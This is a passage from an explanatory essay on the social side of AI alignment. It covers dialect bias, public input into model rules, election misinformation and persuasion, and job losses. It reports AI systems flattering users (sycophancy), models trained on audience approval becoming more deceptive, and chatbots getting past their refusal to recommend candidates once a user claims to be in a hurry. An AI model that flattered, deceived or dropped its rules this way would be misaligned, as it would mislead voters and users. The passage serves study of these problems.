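When the question named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of the dialect they were "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the top five adjectives for each model on a scale from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive:

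| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change for speakers of the dialect was not statistically significant. Overt prejudice had fallen, but covert prejudice remained. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice.

The associations also affected the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. They sentenced murderers to death in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively.

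No real court decides a case this way, so the trials cannot show how much harm the models would do in practice. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were also finished products, so they may have differed in more than human feedback. But the central finding does not depend on either point. A developer who tested only for overt prejudice would have concluded that training had worked, and it took a method from sociolinguistics to show that it had not.

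### What newer tests have found

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same paired tweets to test somewhat newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they rated both versions side by side, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of comparison. However, crowd workers wrote the standard versions, so tidier writing may explain some of the gap on traits such as articulation.

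Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias. Hofmann's team had named the race, not the dialect, so this does not contradict their 2024 result. Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the gaps for about half of the traits when it rated tweets separately, but the benefit was unreliable when it rated them side by side.

Haq and Saldías found that naming race had a different effect. They collected more than 24,000 one-sentence answers on sensitive subjects from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when the user's profile said he was a Black man. They hardly ever refused when the request was in African American English and didn't mention race, but their answers were more negative, especially on politics and religion. The researchers suspect that safety training has taught the models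 to react to explicit words for identity. Their dialect prompt was a single slangy instruction they wrote themselves, so other ways of speaking might have had less effect.

Unequal performance has also persisted. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in both varieties of English, and every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse in dialect. In small open models, dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

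One possible cause was the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments before a model processes it and often needs more fragments for dialect spellings. Elle made nine models process the text one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so how the tokenizer splits words while a model is running cannot fully explain the gap. Elle did not train any models, so the experiment does not show where the gap begins.

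Tests of reward models bear more directly on whose judgments training builds in. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on preference data before and after using software to convert it into African American English. On average, the models agreed with the recorded preferences 4 percentage points less often on the converted data. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the question was in standard English, but when it was in African American English, the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

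It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 gave higher scores to standard English when software had produced the dialect text, but that text may have sounded unnatural. On pairs that people had written, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. Elle found similarly mixed results in ten reward models, which on average scored standard English higher on programming problems and the dialect higher on logic and planning. An earlier paper, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), reports that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to reflect a group's preferences was not enough to correct this.

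There is good evidence that reward models are less reliable on text in dialect, but much weaker evidence that they pass on a consistent bias against it. None of the newer studies repeated the job and trial experiments on the leading models of late 2026, so it remains uncertain how much covert prejudice those models have.

### STELA: rules from four marginalised groups

One response to unrepresentative raters is to ask different people what the rules should be. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with 44 Americans in eight online focus groups, two each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

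Experts on hateful speech listed themes for each group, a language model generated conversations on those themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship, and the chatbot says that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants rated such replies, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again. The researchers turned the participants' reasons into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

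Bergman and colleagues then compared the result with the rules that developers had written for three models. The table gives the percentage of each list that fell into some of their categories.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Impartiality | 21.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Humility about what it knows | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0 |
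| Respect for human rights | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 13.3 |

The participants wanted a chatbot that gave sources, admitted uncertainty and made no assumptions about them. In the African American group, someone called a reply about the digital divide only "partly correct" because it ignored the worse services that states provide to Black schools. A developer could easily have missed that omission.

The low share of rules about harm is harder to interpret because the researchers left out openly toxic conversations to spare the participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. Participants did not have to reach a consensus or write the rules themselves. The project also did not train a model on the rules, so it could not show whether they would reduce harm.

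### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools could not balance the sample by race, and the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

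Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's "group-aware consensus" score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, or about 85 per cent agreement in both groups.

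This rule is stricter than a majority vote. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300, and 90 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller one support a statement. The statement has 75 per cent support overall, but it scores 0.36 and fails.

The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions and trained one model on them. They trained another in the same way on Anthropic's published principles. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's refused to answer.

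The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of stereotypes, the public model was less biased than the other on all nine dimensions, including disability. The improvement looks modest. Claude Instant 1.2, a released product trained without this constitution, did at least as well as the public model on three of the nine dimensions. Huang and colleagues show the differences in a bar chart but do not give the figures in their text. They also had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) described this as an open problem a year later.

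OpenAI has since run a similar exercise, but wrote the text itself. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text where they did not. In a follow-up, OpenAI analysed participants' ratings, from −10 to 10, of what an answer should contain. Such ratings record how much people care, which a choice between two answers does not.

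### Who has the last word

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI amounts to a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this, because either group can block a statement. But this veto doesn't help a group pass a rule it wants. If 95 per cent of the smaller group want a rule that protects them and half of the larger group agree, the score is 0.48 and the rule fails. The veto also belongs only to groups whose overall voting patterns differ. If 5 per cent of each group object strongly to a statement that everyone else supports, it scores 0.90 and passes easily. People who speak a minority dialect could well be spread across both groups in this way.

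Even under a better voting rule, companies and their researchers would still run the vote. They chose the participants, the example conversations, the cut-off and the final wording. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that OpenAI agreed in 2023 to "consider and respond to" the views of 1,000 Americans on the risks of AI, which is not a promise to follow them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey covering several of these projects, concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic control of alignment. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are a partial exception, though the company decided which to accept.

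*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens write and regularly revise the constitution of a publicly owned model. It argues that a public mandate would give the document a legitimacy that no company can claim. In its tests, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens tried to sabotage it, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. That condition is demanding, and meeting it depends on how the state fills the seats. The objection to companies is still strong, because consulting even a representative sample gives the public no authority if the company can ignore its answer.

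Even a fair and binding process might give the wrong answer. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that people "do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences", and their experts found tensions between some of the participants' rules and human rights. The researchers would sometimes defer to experts, which leaves open who chooses those experts. Dönmez and Falenska accept that clearer concepts cannot settle which values should govern a model.

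How much this matters depends on the question. The style of a birthday toast is a matter of taste, and the best judge is the person who asked for it. Whether people landed on the moon is a matter of fact, which no survey can change. Whether someone's dialect should count against them in a job application is a moral question on which most people can be wrong. In a 1933 study of American stereotypes that Hofmann's team used for comparison, the words people most often chose for African Americans included "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid". Even a representative panel of raters in that year might well have taught a reward model the same stereotypes.

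## Disinformation: when a model does what its operator wants

Fair rules and well-chosen raters cannot stop a model from spreading falsehoods if its operator wants to deceive people. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully usually reduces its mistakes, but also makes it more useful to such an operator.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register. The chatbot might give an old date by mistake, which is misinformation. If the voter mentions hearing that registration stays open until election day, the chatbot might agree because agreeable answers scored well in training, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Or a political group might have set up the chatbot to give some voters a date that is too late, which is disinformation because the group intends to deceive. The voter misses the deadline in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

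| Cause of the false belief | What training can do | Effect of following instructions better |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Reward correct answers and teach the model to look things up | Usually fewer errors |
| Sycophancy | Reward answers that stay the same whatever the user believes | Little change, unless the user asks for frankness |
| A deceptive operator | Teach the model to refuse | More effective deception |

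In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the political group's chatbot is directly aligned, since it does what its operator wants, but socially misaligned. Jha and colleagues likewise treat malicious use as a separate source of harm from faults in the training data, so cleaning the data would not prevent that harm.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 midterms

Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for ordinary errors about the American elections of November 2026 (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). Its contractor collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline,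 go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The tools also failed to answer more often in Spanish (32 per cent of voting questions) than in English (14 per cent of the same questions).

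McQue reported on the test for the American broadcaster NPR the day before the vote, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the researchers had accessed Claude partly through its interface for programmers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit answered that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

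NPR tested five chatbots itself, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates. The non-profit's researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude had only applied the criteria in the prompts when making its lists, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one September week. Meta pointed to its spending on safety and security, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

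The companies have a point about frequency, since NPR used few prompts. But it is ordinary for a user to mention being in a hurry, and if that is enough to make a model break a rule, the rule will not stop anyone who wants to get around it.

Developers had tested their models before the election, though not always for what voters needed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reported that two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms. These figures don't measure how often the models then gave the right answer.

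The web pages may also be wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every American county. The more than 3,000 guides contained frequent errors, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-made. Training a model cannot correct these sites, though it can teach the model to prefer an election office's page to an unknown site.

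### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy because raters often like to hear that they are right, and a small tendency is enough. Suppose a user states a false belief and 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer's score is higher by

$$\ln\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41$$

If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour is 0.1, the trained model will agree with the user 98 per cent of the time.

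Something similar happened to a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

People's approval is a poor guide to truth even when they are not looking for flattery. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change participants' opinions on British policy. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants feeling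 that they had learned a lot. Training a model on such impressions will therefore do little to discourage confident falsehoods.

Part of the remedy is technical and requires little knowledge of society. A developer can pay raters to check claims against sources, or penalise a model whose answer changes when only the user's stated opinion changes. But if users return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, the developer has a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in place. A developer who has not noticed the fault needs better methods, as Ted does with his biased hiring software, but one who has measured it and kept it needs a reason to remove it, as Mark does with his polarising recommender.

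### What makes a model persuasive

A deceptive operator needs a model that can change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* later that year, reports the largest experiments on this. In them, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

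| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic request to persuade | +2.3 | −16 for the March GPT-4o, compared with its other prompts |
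| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | +0.4 | Not reported |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

Tailoring messages to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added little. The models persuaded best when they packed a conversation with checkable claims. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation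 for the most persuasive system, compared with about one for the average condition.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. An operator who rewards persuasion and does not measure accuracy may therefore get false claims without asking for them. Training for imitation, by contrast, improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness, so a developer who measures both may not have to give up one to improve the other.

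Safeguards at the leading companies cannot keep this ability scarce. Many small open models can run on a laptop, and choosing replies with a reward model raised the effect of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, from about six points to nine, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In the 2026 experiments, newer models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models' advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, which again suggests that the advantage comes from the volume of claims. A campaign can buy that volume far more cheaply from a model than from a team of debaters.

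### "Moloch's Bargain": competing for an audience

Some operators just want to win and have no wish to lie. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens when a model is trained on its audience's choices. The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each message, gave their thoughts and chose one. The researchers trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

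The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the election figures come from different models. The table instead uses the method in which the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts, and compares each model with its untrained version. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

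| Setting | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so the trade-off between popularity and truthfulness is not inevitable.

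Some of the falsehoods were small. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. El and Zou call this disinformation, but nobody had asked the model to deceive, so "misinformation" fits better. The argument from proxies still explains the falsehoods, because the training objective included approval but not truth.

The main weakness is the simulated audience. Real people acted as the audience in only one check, on sales pitches by Llama. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. The check did not test whether real voters or social media users would reward the same falsehoods, some of which real rivals and journalists might expose.

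### Influence campaigns in 2026

Deceptive operators were already using commercial models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. One group wrote comments and made images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI described this as an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. The deception was partly about who was speaking, so a model trained to make only true statements could still have produced much of the content.

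OpenAI also disrupted a campaign linked to Russia that promoted a supposed research institute with an address in Israel. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. ChatGPT had helped with social media posts promoting the site, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked there were copies of work published elsewhere.

Other campaigns aim to mislead the chatbots themselves. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. People who don't control a chatbot can thus exploit its ordinary errors to deceive users who trust it.

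Models can also run more of an influence campaign than before. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and carry out a multi-step influence operation without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, which no earlier model had done, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Refusal therefore matters more as models improve, because a more capable model that obeys everyone can produce more effective propaganda.

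Some companies' chatbots refused more than others. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article on tests in which several chatbots made realistic pictures of election fraud on request, including one of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

None of this shows how many people the campaigns persuaded. A company's report of banned accounts is good evidence that someone attempted a campaign, but weak evidence that it succeeded. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that all three countries had used AI to plan propaganda, but that it was unclear whether they were using those methods on the midterms.

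### Reasons to doubt the effect

Sceptics argue that we can learn little about politics from persuasion in a paid experiment. Participants in the 2026 study talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people will argue about policy with a stranger's chatbot for that long. The AI's effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, after a median of ten months.

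Distribution limits how much a campaign can shift public opinion this way. If it gets one voter in a thousand to hold such a conversation, a 12.9-point shift among those voters moves the electorate's average opinion by about 0.013 points, of which 0.002 points remain after ten months. Reaching ten times as many people would multiply the effect by ten, whereas a better model would not help much. Demand also limits the effect, because people who want false stories about a politician they dislike could already find plenty, and people who don't want them can ignore new ones.

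Little evidence comes from settings other than surveys, partly for ethical reasons. In one field experiment, researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation and invented identities, and Reddit banned the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in those comments, such as claiming a particular social identity, but this cannot show how many people the comments persuaded.

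The argument from distribution is persuasive for an unknown group seeking an audience, but much less so for a popular chatbot, which already has one. Bot Mutiny cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users used them to search for information. Whoever controls such a product, or the websites it relies on, does not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. The effect of each conversation fades, but repeated use might offset this, though the experiments did not test that.

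### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

A model's ability to produce many relevant facts quickly can also help people give up false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* on 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

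This is good evidence that an accurate chatbot can correct people who agree to talk to it. But if few people will sit through a long political argument with a chatbot, few will volunteer for a long correction from one. Whether a chatbot corrects or misleads people also depends on its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

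Whether the public ends up better informed depends on what chatbots replace. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. People benefit if they ask a reliable chatbot instead of believing a misleading leaflet, but may end up less well informed if they ask a chatbot instead of checking the election office's website.

### What training can fix

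Developers can reduce errors and sycophancy on their own by testing finished answers, in Spanish as well as English, and rewarding accuracy over approval. They also have some motive, because it embarrasses them when their chatbot gives wrong dates.

Training can teach a model to refuse deceptive operators, which makes their work slower and more expensive. But each request can look harmless, as with phishing emails, because it doesn't show that a hundred fake accounts will post the comments. Refusals can also drive operators to other models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's representative said the company had seen people move to open-source models after its safeguards hindered them. The representative was discussing surveillance, but propagandists can also switch models.

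Social media platforms can detect a hundred accounts acting together more easily than developers can, and they decide how widely each post spreads. Developers can help by sharing what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company has done this with authorities and other firms where appropriate.

Law can change incentives that training does not. El and Zou point out that American consumer law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a company whose model makes up product features may be liable. That law does not cover a candidate's campaign statements, and its effect on sellers depends on someone detecting the deception and bringing a case. Until then, the public bears most of the harm. A seller who trains a model to be strictly truthful may lose customers to a rival who trains only for sales, and better alignment methods would help that rival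 just as much.

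## Economic disruption: is lost work an alignment problem?

Lost work is a harder case for the sociotechnical view than bias or propaganda, because a company that replaces staff with AI may break no law and deceive nobody. Suppose a firm employs 2,000 bookkeepers to serve small businesses. It buys an AI system and asks it to keep the accounts accurately and legally. The system does so, and customers find fewer mistakes in their books. The firm then dismisses 1,000 of the bookkeepers, many of whom cannot find other work that pays as well.

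### Whether anything is misaligned

The system meets two of the three ideals of alignment that Jha and colleagues distinguish, because it does its task reliably and is not trying to escape anyone's control. Whether it meets the third, Social Judiciousness, depends on whether the loss of a thousand jobs is an undesirable social trend or an ordinary part of economic growth.

People who call the system misaligned can argue that its objective leaves out the bookkeepers' lost income, the local shops' lost customers and the public cost of unemployment benefits. If it is a safety problem when Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot knocks over a vase, the loss of a thousand livelihoods should be one too. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the system is directly but not socially aligned.

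The opposite view is that the system did its job, and that tax, labour and competition policy should deal with the losses. A system that tried to protect the bookkeepers would have to work slowly or turn accounts away. Its owner would call that disobedience, small businesses would pay more for their accounts, and nobody authorised the system to choose between those businesses and the bookkeepers. The firm could also have cut the same jobs by moving the office abroad or by buying ordinary accounting software, which few people would call misaligned.

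Economists have another reason to doubt that the objective is at fault. They distinguish true externalities, such as smoke from a factory, from losses that reach people through prices and wages. When a new bakery takes customers from an old one, the old baker's loss is largely someone else's gain, and a society that prevented every such loss would stay poor. Most of the bookkeepers' losses are of the second kind, though the cost of their benefits is not.

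The theorem about proxies also fits this case badly, because the firm has not overlooked the bookkeepers' wages. It knows exactly what they are and counts them as a cost, so its objective rewards cutting them. Asking the bookkeepers what they value would tell the firm little it does not already know, and like Mark with his polarising recommender, the firm would still have no reason to act differently.

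Calling an AI system misaligned doesn't show what anyone should do about lost work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count economic harm as part of AI safety, but such a harm can still need a remedy other than changing the model. Which harms a developer could prevent depends on how AI changes work.

### How automation changes jobs and wages

A job consists of several tasks. AI substitutes for a worker when it does one of these tasks in their place, such as copying invoices into a ledger. It complements the worker when it makes them more productive at the remaining tasks, for example by leaving a bookkeeper more time to advise customers. Either way, each worker can serve more customers, so employment depends on whether demand grows fast enough to keep everyone busy.

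Junior staff are more exposed than senior staff because much of their knowledge is codified in textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned from. Experienced staff rely more on tacit knowledge from practice, such as which customer's figures look wrong. A firm may therefore keep its senior bookkeepers and stop hiring trainees. This can harm everyone later, because trainees become experts partly by doing routine work. Unlike most of the bookkeepers' losses, this harm is a true externality, since no single firm has enough reason to train people whom a rival can hire away once they are good.

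Automation can also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, including software and the companies that sell it. The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. For the bookkeeping firm, it is

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay per worker}}{\text{accounts per worker} \times \text{price per account}}$$

Suppose each bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year and handles 50 accounts, and customers pay $2,000 per account. With AI, a bookkeeper can handle 120.

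| | Staff | Accounts | Price | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 100,000 | $2,000 | $200m | $120m | 60% |
| With AI, few new customers | 1,000 | 120,000 | $2,000 | $240m | $60m | 25% |
| With AI, many new customers | 2,500 | 300,000 | $2,000 | $600m | $150m | 25% |
| With AI, many new customers and a lower price | 2,500 | 300,000 | $1,000 | $300m | $150m | 50% |

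In the second row, output rises by a fifth while wages halve. In the third, the firm hires more people than before, yet the labour share is still 25 per cent because pay has not risen with productivity. The labour share can therefore fall whether employment rises or falls. In the last row, rivals have forced the price down, so customers get much of the gain and the labour share recovers to 50 per cent. The example exaggerates the fall in the labour share across the whole economy, because part of what the firm pays for software becomes wages at the company that makes it.

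### Payroll records of young Americans

The most detailed evidence of lost work comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It divided occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up an occupation's tasks.

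They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the same occupations, employment grew by about 10 per cent among workers aged 35 to 49.

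The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because those already in them left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than before. This harm differs from the one in the bookkeeping example because nobody is dismissed, and a graduate who never gets an interview may not know that AI had anything to do with it.

AI may not have caused the employment gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to remote work, pandemic disruption and overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent a year later, long after interest rates had peaked.

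Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In a version of the analysis that uses firms observed since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut this to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons other than AI, or AI may mainly affect graduate work, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

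Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Earlier versions of the study emphasised estimates that adjusted for changes at each firm. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that those estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe the findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap. That description is fair, because the records show which workers are missing from the payroll but not how many of them would be there without AI.

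### Studies that find little or no effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same damage in unemployment and found none. They used the monthly American household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

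Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline elsewhere, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only 1.9 per cent lower. Unemployment figures would not show the harm to someone who settles for a worse job. A finding of "no significant increase" is also consistent with an effect too small for a household survey to detect.

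French evidence suggests a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Contract terminations had also fallen, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. France has different labour laws, so a purely American explanation is less likely. The French evidence does not rule out causes common to both countries, such as a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts young people most because they don't already have jobs.

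### What AI companies' own data can show

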